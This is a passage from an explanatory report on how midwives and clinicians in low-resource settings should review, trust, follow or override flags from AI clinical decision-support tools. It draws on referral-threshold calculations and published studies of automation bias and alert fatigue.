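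A nurse cares more about whether the retrieved passages will improve the answer. Ren tested whether the score could predict this, using the older Gemma 3n model and a plain prompt, and the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. Using retrieval only on the questions where it helped would have raised the share of key facts from 30% to 35%, so a better predictor could have improved the answers. Ren did not repeat the test with the model now in the app, which might give a different result.

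A percentage beside a diagnosis can also mislead if it is poorly calibrated. When a tool is well calibrated, diagnoses it labels 80% likely are right about 80% of the time. Walusimbi and colleagues report an average gap of 27.5 percentage points between stated probability and actual accuracy for Aletheia, the Ugandan diagnostic assistant, and the gap was widest for critical conditions. The figure is rough because it comes from only ten test cases. The team chose to show the diagnoses in order, with a severity label and a bar, instead of relying on the percentages. That is sensible, although a bar drawn in proportion to the probability gives the clinician much the same impression as the number.

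Some confidence measures do track errors, including the one in the ultrasound study by Gomes and colleagues. Buyers should ask for evidence of this, ideally from patients like their own. For language models, Ren suggests looking for a signal in the answers, such as whether repeated answers agree. Generating three answers would take MAM-AI over two minutes on the test tablet, and all three could contain the same mistake.

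### Reviewing cases afterwards

A later reviewer needs to know what the midwife entered, what the tool displayed, which version of the tool she used and what she then did. MAM-AI's guideline library has a version number and a digital fingerprint for every document, so a reviewer can identify the exact text behind an answer. HelpMum's app keeps conversations on the phone and uploads them when it reconnects.

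Aletheia never sends data, and Walusimbi and colleagues deliberately left out usage reporting. After each step, the clinician can save the output unchanged, correct it and save it, or save nothing. A visiting supervisor could learn a lot from the corrections. The saved cases contain symptoms, sex and an age band but no name or patient number, so a thief would learn little from them. However, a reviewer cannot find out what happened to the patient. A case number that also appears in the clinic's paper register would solve this without putting names on the device.

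A senior clinician can read a sample of cases, but will not have time to read them all. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study of a connected tool in Nairobi, includes a form for reviewing cases. Reviewers score parts of a clinical officer's notes, such as the history, vital signs and examination, and select from a list of specific comments. The form includes instructions to consider local diseases and resources, and to expect shorter notes than a doctor would write. Without such instructions, a specialist might mark down a clinical officer for not ordering a test that the clinic cannot do. A supervisor could use a similar form on paper during a monthly visit.

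### Finding the women the tool missed

Reviewing only the flagged cases can reveal false alarms but not missed cases. *System X* (Mustafa, Ammara and colleagues, 2025) describes a connected voice tool in a Pakistani hospital that raised more than 300 flags across 502 patient records in seven months. Senior gynaecologists reviewed the flags, so their review can't show how many women the tool should have flagged but didn't.

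False alarms are easier to find than missed cases because a doctor at the hospital examines the woman and finds nothing wrong. A woman whose condition the tool missed goes home. If she has a seizure a week later, she may go to a different hospital or die on the way, and the clinic may never hear of it.

Nurses at Noora Health continually audit its message-flagging system, though they work online. They can mark any flag as unnecessary and any unflagged message as an emergency. By the time Jagga and colleagues wrote, the new system had handled 152,421 messages and flagged 28,535. Nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as unnecessary and did not report more missed emergencies than before.

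The figure for false alarms is probably too low, since 38% of flags were wrong in the test. The live messages may have been easier to classify, but nurses in a hurry may also leave some false alarms unmarked, and Noora plans to check their corrections. The number of missed emergencies is less certain. If the system misses 19% of emergencies in use, as it did in the test, it has failed to flag roughly 4,000 to 5,500 of them. Nurses also read those messages and probably recognised many of the emergencies, but a count that relies on nurses will omit any they also missed.

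Reviewers should therefore look at unflagged patients as well. In the British study *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025), a clinician judged each problem the software reported and looked for any it had missed. The researchers could not rely on coded records to show which patients had problems, because doctors changed medicines within three months for 30.8% of patients whose earlier review had recorded a problem and 30.2% of those whose review had recorded none.

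Random sampling finds few missed cases when they are rare. If one unflagged woman in 100 is ill, a supervisor who reads 50 unflagged records has only about a 40% chance of seeing at least one case. Starting from bad outcomes is more efficient. The supervisor can take the district hospital's list of women with eclampsia, severe bleeding or a stillbirth, find out which clinics they attended, and look up what the tool displayed for each woman. Records of women just below the threshold for a flag also deserve more attention than other unflagged records.

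Some women never reach the hospital, so a community health worker needs to visit or phone both the women the clinic referred and a sample of those it did not. If a flagged woman gets magnesium sulphate in time and never has a seizure, the flag may look like a false alarm. Reviewers should therefore record her treatment and her condition on arrival as well as her outcome.

A midwife who suspects that a tool contributed to harm needs a way to report it without mobile data, such as a phone call or a paper form sent with the monthly returns. She should keep a copy of what the tool displayed, whether or not the law requires it, because the same question may produce a different answer after an update. If the fault is serious, the programme has to warn every other clinic. An offline phone will keep running the faulty version until someone replaces it, so supervisors may have to ring or text each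 clinic and tell staff to stop using the tool.

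## When should a clinician follow a flag, and when override it?

A midwife can be right to refer a flagged woman even when the flag is probably false. Whether to refer depends on how likely the woman is to be ill and how the harm of an unnecessary journey compares with the harm of keeping an ill woman at the clinic.

In an example with invented numbers, a tool screens 1,000 pregnant women for severe pre-eclampsia, and 30 of them have it. The tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

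| | Severe pre-eclampsia | No severe pre-eclampsia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | 97 | 124 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 873 | 876 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Only 27 of the 124 flags (about 22%) are right. A midwife who sees more than three false flags for every true one may well conclude that the tool is useless.

### A threshold for referral

Suppose the midwife has no way to check a flag and must either refer the woman or keep her at the clinic. Let C be the net harm of a needless referral, including the journey, the money and the time away from home. Let B be the net benefit of a needed one. If the woman has probability p of being ill, referring her does more good than harm on average when

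pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C / (C + B)

Pauker and Kassirer published this rule in 1975 for treatment decisions. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines the benefit as the difference treatment makes to a patient who has the disease, and the harm as the difference it makes to one who doesn't. The rule also suits referral, which *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* (Bisoffi, Tinto and colleagues, 2013) lists among the decisions that need such a threshold.

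If a needed referral does 20 times as much good as a needless one does harm, B = 20C and the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A flagged woman's risk is 22%, so the midwife should refer her. Of the 124 flagged women, 27 need referral and 97 don't, so referring them all has a net benefit of 27 × 20C − 97C = 443C.

B is the net benefit of referral, which is less than the full harm of the disease. Suppose a serious complication is 42 times as bad as a needless journey, and hospital care prevents half of these complications. Referral then prevents 21C of harm on average, and subtracting C for the journey gives the 20C in the example. If the hospital has run out of magnesium sulphate, B is smaller and the threshold rises.

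In a clinic where only 5 of 1,000 women were ill, about 4% of flags would be correct, so a flag alone would no longer justify referral.

The rule can also show what weighting an existing threshold implies. The 25% cut-off that Payne and colleagues suggest for miniPIERS makes sense if one needed referral is worth three needless ones. At 20 to 1, the threshold would be about 5%, and even the average woman in their study, with a risk of 12.5%, would be well above it. The comparison is rough because some women who have no complication within 48 hours would still benefit from hospital care, but that is a reason for a lower threshold. A ministry that adopts the 25% figure should decide whether it agrees with the three-to-one weighting.

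### What a normal check changes

The midwife can usually check something, such as the woman's blood pressure, urine and symptoms. A likelihood ratio measures how much a result should change her estimate of the chance that the woman is ill. It is the share of ill women who get that result divided by the share of healthy women who get it. If the check is normal in 9% of ill women and 90% of healthy women, the ratio for a normal result is 0.1.

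The calculation uses odds, which here are the number of ill women for each healthy one:

- Odds after the flag: 27 / 97 = 0.278
- Odds after a normal check: 0.278 × 0.1 = 0.0278
- Probability: 0.0278 / 1.0278 = 2.7%

This is below 4.8%, so overriding the flag becomes reasonable. The midwife in Luweero who ruled out eclampsia during a delivery followed the same logic, though probably without the numbers.

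A weaker check, with a likelihood ratio of 0.3, would leave the probability at 7.7%, and the woman should still go. To justify overriding the flag in this example, the ratio has to be below about 0.18. It also has to hold for women the tool has already flagged, which is less likely if the check repeats what the tool measured.

Even 2.7% means that one in 37 women whose flags the midwife overrides is ill. The midwife should therefore set a time for the next check and explain the danger signs before each woman leaves.

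Checking is not always worth the time. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) replaces the single risk threshold with two, and testing is useful only when the risk falls between them. Below the lower threshold, a clinician should neither test nor treat. Above the upper one, she should treat without testing, because even after a normal result the risk would be high enough to justify treatment.

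Assuming the check in the example takes no time or money, the two thresholds are about 0.5% and 33%. A flagged woman with a 22% risk is between them, so the midwife should check before deciding. If the woman also has severe symptoms that raise her risk above 33%, the midwife should arrange transport and do any further checks while they wait. Bisoffi and colleagues explain that a slow or expensive check narrows the range in which checking is worthwhile, because its benefit must outweigh the delay or expense.

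### When a policy of allowing overrides pays

A ministry has to decide whether to let staff override flags in general, and so it needs to know how well they choose. Suppose a clinician dismisses a share f of the false flags and a share t of the true ones. She saves f × 97 needless referrals and loses t × 27 needed ones. Her overrides do more good than harm when

f × 97 × C > t × 27 × B, which means f / t > (27 / 97) × (B / C)

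With B = 20C, the right-hand side is about 5.6, so the clinician must dismiss false flags at more than 5.6 times the rate at which she dismisses true ones.

One clinician dismisses 60% of false flags and 5% of true ones, a ratio of 12. She spares 58 women a needless journey but does not refer one or two who needed to go, for a net gain of 31C over following every flag. Another clinician also dismisses 60% of false flags, but she dismisses 20% of true ones, a ratio of 3. She spares the same 58 women but does not refer five or six who are ill, for a net loss of 50C. A supervisor who counted only dismissed false flags would rate the two clinicians equally.

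The table compares these clinicians with simpler policies. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, recommend including the extremes of treating everyone and treating nobody, because a tool is not worth using unless it beats both.

| Policy | Needed referrals | Needless referrals | Ill women not referred | Net benefit |
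|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer nobody | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Refer everyone | 30 | 970 | 0 | −370C |
| Refer every flagged woman | 27 | 97 | 3 | 443C |
| Dismiss 60% of false and 5% of true flags | 25.7 | 38.8 | 4.4 | 474C |
| Dismiss 60% of false and 20% of true flags | 21.6 | 38.8 | 8.4 | 393C |
| Check every flagged woman, refer if abnormal | 24.6 | 9.7 | 5.4 | 482C |

The bedside check does best because it avoids 87 needless journeys, although it leaves more ill women at the clinic than following every flag does. Someone who thinks that avoiding needless journeys can never justify one more missed case will reject this result and want a much higher value for B.

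The more often a tool's flags are right, the harder it is for clinicians to improve on them by overriding. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes an offline language model that checked 213 past prescriptions from a Chinese hospital. The model flagged 77, of which 62 had a real problem. Two junior pharmacists dismissed 10 of the 15 false flags and only one of the 62 true ones.

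The pharmacists' ratio was 41, far better than either clinician's in the example. But because most of the flags were right, they would have needed a ratio of about 83 if a missed error were 20 times as bad as a needless query. Their overrides did more good than harm only if a missed error was less than ten times as bad as a needless query. That is plausible for this sample, where most of the errors were drugs that did not suit the recorded diagnosis, but much less plausible for a warning of eclampsia. The ratio is also fragile, since one more wrong dismissal would have halved it.

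A clinician who dismisses flags at random has a ratio of 1. When a flag is worth following, that ratio is too low for overriding to improve on following it. Bail decisions in an American city suggest that even experienced people can override no better than chance. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of those judges did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

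*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that the better judges gave more weight to relevant facts that the algorithm left out, such as drug use. The weaker ones became stricter after hearing an unrelated case in which someone on release had been arrested for a serious crime. Courts are very different from maternity clinics, but a midwife also has better grounds for overriding a flag if she knows something the tool does not. A run of recent false alarms is a poor reason to dismiss the next flag, unless it shows that the tool is faulty or that the disease is rarer than expected.

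### When the tool gives reassurance

A midwife can also override the tool by acting on danger signs in a woman it did not flag. Researchers who study alarms distinguish between how people respond to a warning and how they respond when there is none. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* describes the tendency to accept the absence of an alarm as proof that nothing is wrong. Someone who responds to every alarm can still have this tendency.

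In the example, 3 of the 876 unflagged women (0.3%) are ill. The absence of a flag is therefore strong evidence that a woman is well, and a vague worry alone shouldn't outweigh it. A danger sign raises an unflagged woman's risk above 4.8% only if it is at least about 15 times as common in ill women as in healthy ones.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60% of ill women and 3% of healthy women have a particular sign. An unflagged woman with this sign has a 6.4% risk, and the midwife should refer her. A headache might be present in 60% of ill women and 20% of healthy women. It raises an unflagged woman's risk only to 1%, which is too low for referral but high enough to justify the bedside check. If the check is abnormal, her risk rises to about 9% and the midwife should refer her.

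These figures assume that the tool has not already counted the sign. The miniPIERS model, for example, already counts headache. Clinicians should not stop to do this calculation in a clear emergency such as a seizure, because the woman's risk is then far above any reasonable threshold, whatever the tool shows.

Both kinds of override use the same 4.8% threshold, but a midwife needs to be right only once in 21 times for escalating to be worthwhile, compared with at least 20 times in 21 for standing down. This is the main reason many rules let staff raise the level of concern freely but require a check before they lower it. A needless referral is also discovered sooner than a missed case.

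England's *Maternity Early Warning Score (MEWS)* is a chart that adds up points for abnormal vital signs. If a health worker, the woman or her family is worried, staff should consider escalating even when the score is below the usual trigger. The chart has no matching instruction for lowering the response when a midwife feels reassured. NHS England's *National maternity triage specification* applies the same principle to telephone calls, where staff should invite a woman to come in if she is still worried after speaking to them.

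Some charts used in African hospitals require staff to check a warning by repeating the observations. *Implementation and evaluation of obstetric early warning systems in tertiary care hospitals* describes a Nigerian chart in which, after a score of 2, staff repeat observations after 30 minutes and call a doctor if the score has not fallen. A score of 3 or more requires an immediate review. *Maternal early warning system (MEWS) model* describes an Ethiopian chart that also requires repeat observations within 30 minutes of a trigger, followed by questions and an examination to confirm the finding.

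None of these charts is an AI tool, and a rural clinic should be careful about copying the English one. *Development of a national maternity early warning score* (Gerry, Bedford and colleagues, 2024) found that 18% of sets of observations from healthy women were high enough to trigger escalation. The study had too few bad outcomes to test how well the score finds women who are deteriorating. In an English hospital, a false trigger may take a few minutes of a colleague's time. If escalation at a health post means a day's travel, C is far larger. A clinic could keep the principle by making the free step a quick one, such as a repeat measurement or, when there is a phone signal, a call to the hospital.

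*CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* combined one emergency doctor's chest X-ray readings with an AI's in two ways. Escalating when either the doctor or the AI flagged an X-ray gave 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Escalating only when both flagged it gave 45% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity.

If the same figures applied to the 1,000 women, acting on either would have a net benefit of 443C, compared with 265C for requiring both. Requiring both would be better only if B were less than about 7C. The researchers combined readings made separately, so the result does not show what happens when a doctor sees the AI's answer first.

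### Distance, money and the woman's wishes

Distance raises C, because a longer journey costs more and keeps the woman away from home for longer. If a needless referral from a remote clinic does three times as much harm as one in the example, and B stays the same, the threshold rises from 4.8% to 13%. A flagged woman who has had no check should still be referred, because her estimated risk is 22%. But if a weak check has lowered that estimate to 7.7%, a midwife near the hospital should refer her, while a midwife at the remote clinic should keep her under observation.

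However, distance also changes B. A woman who stays and gets worse during the night may be too far away to reach help in time, so leaving early is worth more. If B doubles as C triples, the threshold is only 7%, and the remote midwife should refer the woman after all. A blanket rule that remote clinics should refer less could therefore be dangerous. The threshold rises if the journey is risky or the hospital has no blood or surgeon.

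The midwife may also have options between referring the woman and sending her home, such as starting treatment, keeping her overnight or arranging for her to stay near the hospital. Each has its own C and B, and a precaution with a small C is worthwhile at a much lower risk than would justify a long journey.

Deciding whose losses to count is harder. The family may pay for the car, but if the district has only one ambulance, a needless trip can also delay help for another woman who is bleeding. A calculation for one woman also leaves out how false flags affect responses to later flags. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set safety alarms to go off at the slightest deviation so that they miss little, and that frequent false alarms can make people slower to respond to later ones.

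The woman's own values can also change the threshold. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for them by multiplying the harm of treatment by a number that reflects how heavily the patient weighs it. If a woman minds a needless hospital stay twice as much as the example assumes, perhaps because she has nobody to look after her other children, her threshold rises from 4.8% to 9%. A woman who lost a baby in an earlier pregnancy might want to go to hospital at 2%.

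The midwife can't work this out from the flag, so she has to ask. She can say that about one in five women with this warning has the illness, describe what could happen if the woman stays, and find out what would make the journey difficult. Sometimes the obstacle is a practical one that the clinic can help with, such as transport money. If the woman still declines, a risk above the threshold justifies explaining the danger again and agreeing on a plan for close monitoring, but not sending her against her will.

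### Values that are hard to put into numbers

B and C are hard to measure because they combine deaths, disability, debt, fear and lost work, which have no common unit. Putting a price on a woman's life can also seem offensive. Bisoffi and colleagues accept that it is distasteful, but argue that health services with limited money already do it implicitly. Any tool with a threshold does so too, because the threshold implies a ratio of B to C even if the developers did not choose one deliberately.

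This answers the moral objection better than the practical one, because a calculation can depend heavily on the value someone picks. Bisoffi and colleagues studied malaria in rural Burkina Faso, where nurses run most small clinics. When they counted only deaths, the threshold for treating a feverish adult was a 7.1% chance of malaria. When they added €2 for the drugs and valued each death averted at €3,150, the threshold rose to 52.5%. At €525 per death averted, treatment was not worth its cost even for an adult who certainly had malaria.

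Sometimes the decision is the same whatever value is placed on a life. For young children in the rainy season, the chance that a fever was due to malaria was 63%, and the treatment threshold was between 0.3% and 5.4% under every assumption, so a nurse could treat them without choosing a value.

The advice in the 1,000-woman example also holds across a fairly wide range of ratios of B to C. The midwife should follow an unchecked flag if B is more than 3.6 times C, and can override it after a normal check if B is less than about 36 times C. People who disagree about whether the right ratio is 10 or 30 would therefore give her the same advice. To judge a model, Vickers and colleagues recommend first agreeing on a reasonable range of thresholds and then checking whether the model helps across all of it. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) similarly reports results for seven cost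 ratios, from 0.1 to 9, for AI that helps allocate donated kidneys.

Vickers and colleagues also suggest a way to find the range of thresholds without putting a value on anything. They imagine a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one serious cancer, which implies a threshold of 10%. A district could ask its midwives, doctors and local mothers how many women they would send to hospital so that one who is seriously ill arrives in time. An answer of 21 gives the 4.8% used here. If the answers ranged from 5 to 50, the thresholds would run from 20% down to 2%. An unchecked flag would justify referral at any threshold in that range, but after a normal check the people who answered 50 would still want the woman referred.

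## How do clinicians respond to AI advice, and can training improve it?

Overriding AI advice helps only when the advice is wrong, and experiments show that clinicians often misjudge when to override. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) distinguishes over-reliance, which is following the AI when it is wrong, from under-reliance, which is overriding it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Training that only makes staff more suspicious of a tool could reduce over-reliance while increasing under-reliance, so a fair test of training has to measure both.

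### Ten clinicians estimate a baby's age

A gestational age estimate is almost always off by some amount, so it is hard to call it right or wrong. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) instead compare the AI's estimate with the clinician's own first estimate. By this standard, the clinician should move towards the AI's estimate only if it is closer to the truth than her own.

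Suppose a baby's true gestational age is 28 weeks. A clinician first estimates 24 weeks, and the model estimates 27. Revising her estimate to 26 is appropriate reliance, and staying at 24 is under-reliance. If she first estimates 28 and the model estimates 25, moving to 27 is over-reliance.

The Oxford team asked nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor to estimate gestational age from 65 ultrasound images of babies' heads, in three stages at least a day apart. In the first stage they saw only the image. In the second they also saw the model's estimate, a range of about two weeks. In the third they also saw an explanation, which highlighted parts of the image and showed similar-looking parts of scans from the model's training.

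| What the clinicians saw | Average error (days) | Estimates within the model's range | Appropriate reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 23.5 | 35% | – |
| Image and model's estimate | 15.7 | 70% | 66% |
| Image, estimate and explanation | 14.3 | 73% | 69% |
| (Model alone) | 9.4 | – | – |

The model's estimates clearly helped. The further improvement with explanations was small enough to be due to chance, and practice could also explain it, because everyone went through the stages in the same order.

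The clinicians would have done better on average by copying the model every time. With explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. But the clinicians were not used to judging gestational age by eye, because sonographers normally measure the head and compare the result with a growth chart. A midwife using a blind sweep also has no practised way of judging the number of days she is given, so in that respect the experiment may fit her work better than a sonographer's.

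Individual clinicians also differed widely from the averages. In the second stage, one clinician's estimates fell within the model's range for 29% of the images, and two clinicians' for all of them. Explanations reduced the average error of six clinicians and increased that of the other four, by up to 4.6 days. One of the four wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its estimates.

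Nicolson and colleagues found that none of the characteristics they recorded beforehand, including age and experience, predicted which clinicians would benefit from explanations, although ten participants are too few to rule out a moderate link. Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to improve more. Trainers could therefore learn something by asking staff whether a feature helps them, but only after staff have tried it.

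Doctors can also rely too little on language models. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why access to GPT-4 helped so little. The doctors may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed good suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

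### When the advice is wrong

The best-known experiment on over-reliance is an older one on breast screening by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Sánchez gives the results:

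| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Long | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these mammograms wrong. The gap overstates the harm of having the tool because it compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice.

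In a smaller study with a better comparison, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, they typically caught 71% alone and 39% with the AI. This result is more worrying for midwives because it suggests that when a tool raises no flag, it can make them less likely to notice danger signs they would have caught without it.

People also over-rely on advice from other people. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by about the same amount whether they thought it came from a human expert or an AI. A midwife who follows a wrong flag from an AI may be responding much as she would to the same advice from a doctor by phone.

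Doctors who have studied AI can still follow its mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had put serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

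The doctors offered error-free suggestions scored 84.9% for their reasoning, and those offered flawed ones scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. This difference is averaged over all six cases, so if it came entirely from the three with flawed suggestions, it was about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the flawed advice may have been larger still.

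The course did not make doctors immune, but the trial had no untrained comparison group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested changes to the screen instead. Seventy-two AI-trained doctors diagnosed six cases, again with errors in three of the suggestions. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, plus a traffic light and an accuracy rating for each suggestion. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the others (uncertainty range 1.4 to 13.9).

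An offline clinic could not easily copy this, because the traffic light was based on the average rating from three other language models, and a phone that can barely run one small model cannot run three more. The general accuracy figure would be easy to show on a phone, but the trial tested the two cues together, so that figure may have contributed little.

### Would midwives respond in the same way?

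These experiments tested doctors, sonographers and other specialists in reading scans, mostly on images or written cases with no patient at risk. A midwife seeing a woman in person can repeat a blood pressure reading or ask her a question, which should make some errors easier to catch.

Other differences make over-reliance more likely. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often, and that people defer more to outputs that are harder to check. A rural midwife is usually a generalist with nobody to consult. On this evidence, she is more likely to accept a wrong gestational age than a wrong blood pressure reading, because blood pressure is easier to check.

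Tiredness may also make clinicians less likely to correct an AI's mistakes, because repeating six sweeps at the end of a night shift takes a lot of extra effort. In an experiment with 2,784 people, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to make corrections when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI.

The size of the effects depends on how often the tool is right, so it does not carry over to maternity care. The radiologists saw good advice most of the time, which gave them some reason to trust it. In the earlier pre-eclampsia example, 78% of the flags were false, so a midwife might start to ignore them. The greater risk is therefore over-reliance when outputs are usually right, as with gestational age, and under-reliance when the tool flags rare conditions.

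### Warnings left in red

Clinicians who see too many warnings may stop reading them, a problem known as alert fatigue. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, designed its AI tool with this risk in mind. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* covers 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics in early 2025. The tool needed an internet connection because it sent the notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it supported clinical officers in general primary care, not maternity care. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

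An earlier version gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version checked the notes automatically each time the clinician finished a section. It graded its response by colour:

- Green meant no concern, and a tick appeared.
- Yellow meant a moderate concern, and a bell appeared that the clinician could open or ignore.
- Red meant a possible safety problem, and a message appeared that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

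After reading a red warning, the clinician could still leave the plan unchanged.

Penda changed many details after watching people use the tool. Early versions gave red warnings for gaps in the patient's history that no busy clinician would fill, so Penda relaxed that rule but kept red warnings for missing vital signs. Without the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was coming. Penda had also considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. A maternity tool has the same problem if its flag appears after the midwife has told a woman that all is well.

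Speed mattered more than Penda expected. When many clinicians used the tool at once, responses arrived too late to be useful, so engineers reduced the average wait to under three seconds. Penda also preferred a fast model to a slower one that might reason better. MAM-AI took 43 seconds per answer on a flagship tablet, so an offline tool that worked like Penda's would need to use simple rules for its interruptions and keep the language model for questions that can wait.

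Penda tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. For comparison, it also ran the tool for clinicians who could not see the warnings. At first, the share was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the warnings were having little effect. It later fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the warnings and stayed at about 40% among the others.

Penda fixed the delays, colleagues at each clinic coached their peers, and managers contacted clinicians who rarely acted on warnings. Each clinician also received a personal score and learned how it ranked against colleagues' scores. Because all this happened at about the same time, the study cannot separate the effect of coaching from the rest. Even with these changes, the clinicians who left the most warnings unresolved got worse again towards the end.

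A more serious weakness of the measure is that correctly dismissing a mistaken red warning lowers a clinician's score, while following every warning gives a perfect score. Among the best-scoring tenth of clinicians, the share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to zero, which could mean either excellent care or complete deference to the warnings.

Doctors who reviewed the notes found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red warning about the diagnosis, compared with 21% of those that ended with green, so the colours were informative. But they found no serious diagnostic error in more than half of the visits that ended with red, so many of those dismissals may have been reasonable. Programmes that rank staff should also review a sample of dismissed warnings and credit correct dismissals.

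Overall, the reviewers found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. They made about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. In the first month, before the coaching began, they made only 4% fewer treatment errors, a difference that could have been due to chance. Eight days after their visits, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it said they felt no better, which could also be due to chance. Penda followed the study with a trial in 2026.

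### Choosing among suggestions in Kano

Penda's reviewers judged care from the notes, and better notes can make care look better than it was. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having a doctor examine the same patients. At two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers with three-year diplomas saw 660 patients. People with this training are the main providers in many public clinics.

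Each worker examined a patient, wrote a care plan, and could revise it after a connected language model commented on it. The researchers had taught the workers to treat the comments as possibly flawed and to adopt only those they agreed with. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without being told which was which. Nobody carried out the workers' plans, so a bad choice could not hurt anyone.

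The workers said the tool helped them give better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions in 54%. But the doctors saw almost no improvement in the plans. They found an error in 64% of the originals, and the share was only 0.9 percentage points lower after revision, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The model made about 3.8 suggestions per patient, and the workers followed 34% of them. Abaluck and colleagues used another language model to judge whether each suggestion would bring the plan closer to the doctor's. About half would have done so, and the researchers conclude that workers were only slightly better than chance at choosing those. Their figures allow a closer look:

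| Type of suggestion | Followed, when it moved the plan towards the doctor's | Followed, when it moved the plan away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All, including history and examination | 37% | 34% |

The workers judged suggestions about tests poorly but were clearly better at judging suggestions about prescriptions and advice. The overall figures look worse partly because many useful suggestions concerned the patient's history or examination, and workers rarely followed these. The result is therefore less discouraging for human oversight than it first appears. A training programme in Kano would do best to start with suggestions about tests. However, the doctor's plan is not always right, and some of the classifications may be wrong.

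A different kind of failure occurred in one patient's case, when a worker misread the model's advice. The model advised making sure a malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug. The patient did have malaria, so the drug was the right one. Short, direct wording might prevent more errors of this kind than lessons about automation bias would.

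Three academic doctors also read the notes for 59 patients, whom the researchers had selected because the first ratings were high or had changed a lot. The share of plans in which the academics found errors was about 16 percentage points lower after revision. The doctors who had examined these patients saw no clear improvement. Much of the disagreement was about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, because the academics placed more value on their extra treatment. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the examining doctors may have known that the treatment was unlikely to work for a particular patient. Either way, Penda's results might have looked less impressive to doctors who had met the patients.

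### What staff need to learn

Staff first need to know that a language model has only the patient information the health worker types, so an incomplete history leads to poor advice. Abaluck and colleagues tested this by giving the model the doctor's record of symptoms and examination instead of the health worker's. Its suggestions about tests then came closer to the doctor's choices, but its suggestions about prescriptions barely changed. Training in history-taking may therefore improve some of the advice, though the model still made many unhelpful suggestions.

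Lessons about errors should teach the specific weaknesses of the tool, such as that a blind-sweep model has had little testing after 37 weeks, or that a search may fail when a midwife uses a medical term instead of plain words. A general warning that AI can make mistakes gives her nothing to act on. She also needs to practise the check for each weakness on a real person until it is quick, because people skip checks that take effort.

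Recording a disagreement must also be quick. The Kano workers reported a model error in only 0.5% of visits, although more than half of them said at the end of the study that the model had made errors. Abaluck and colleagues suspect that workers avoided reporting errors because they had to write an explanation for each one. A midwife could instead note the tool's output, what she did and the finding that decided it, for example "flagged, kept here, BP 118/74 twice". Sánchez reports similar advice for doctors, who should be able to give a reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation other than that the system produced it. Recording why a midwife followed a flag is also useful because it can reveal over-reliance.

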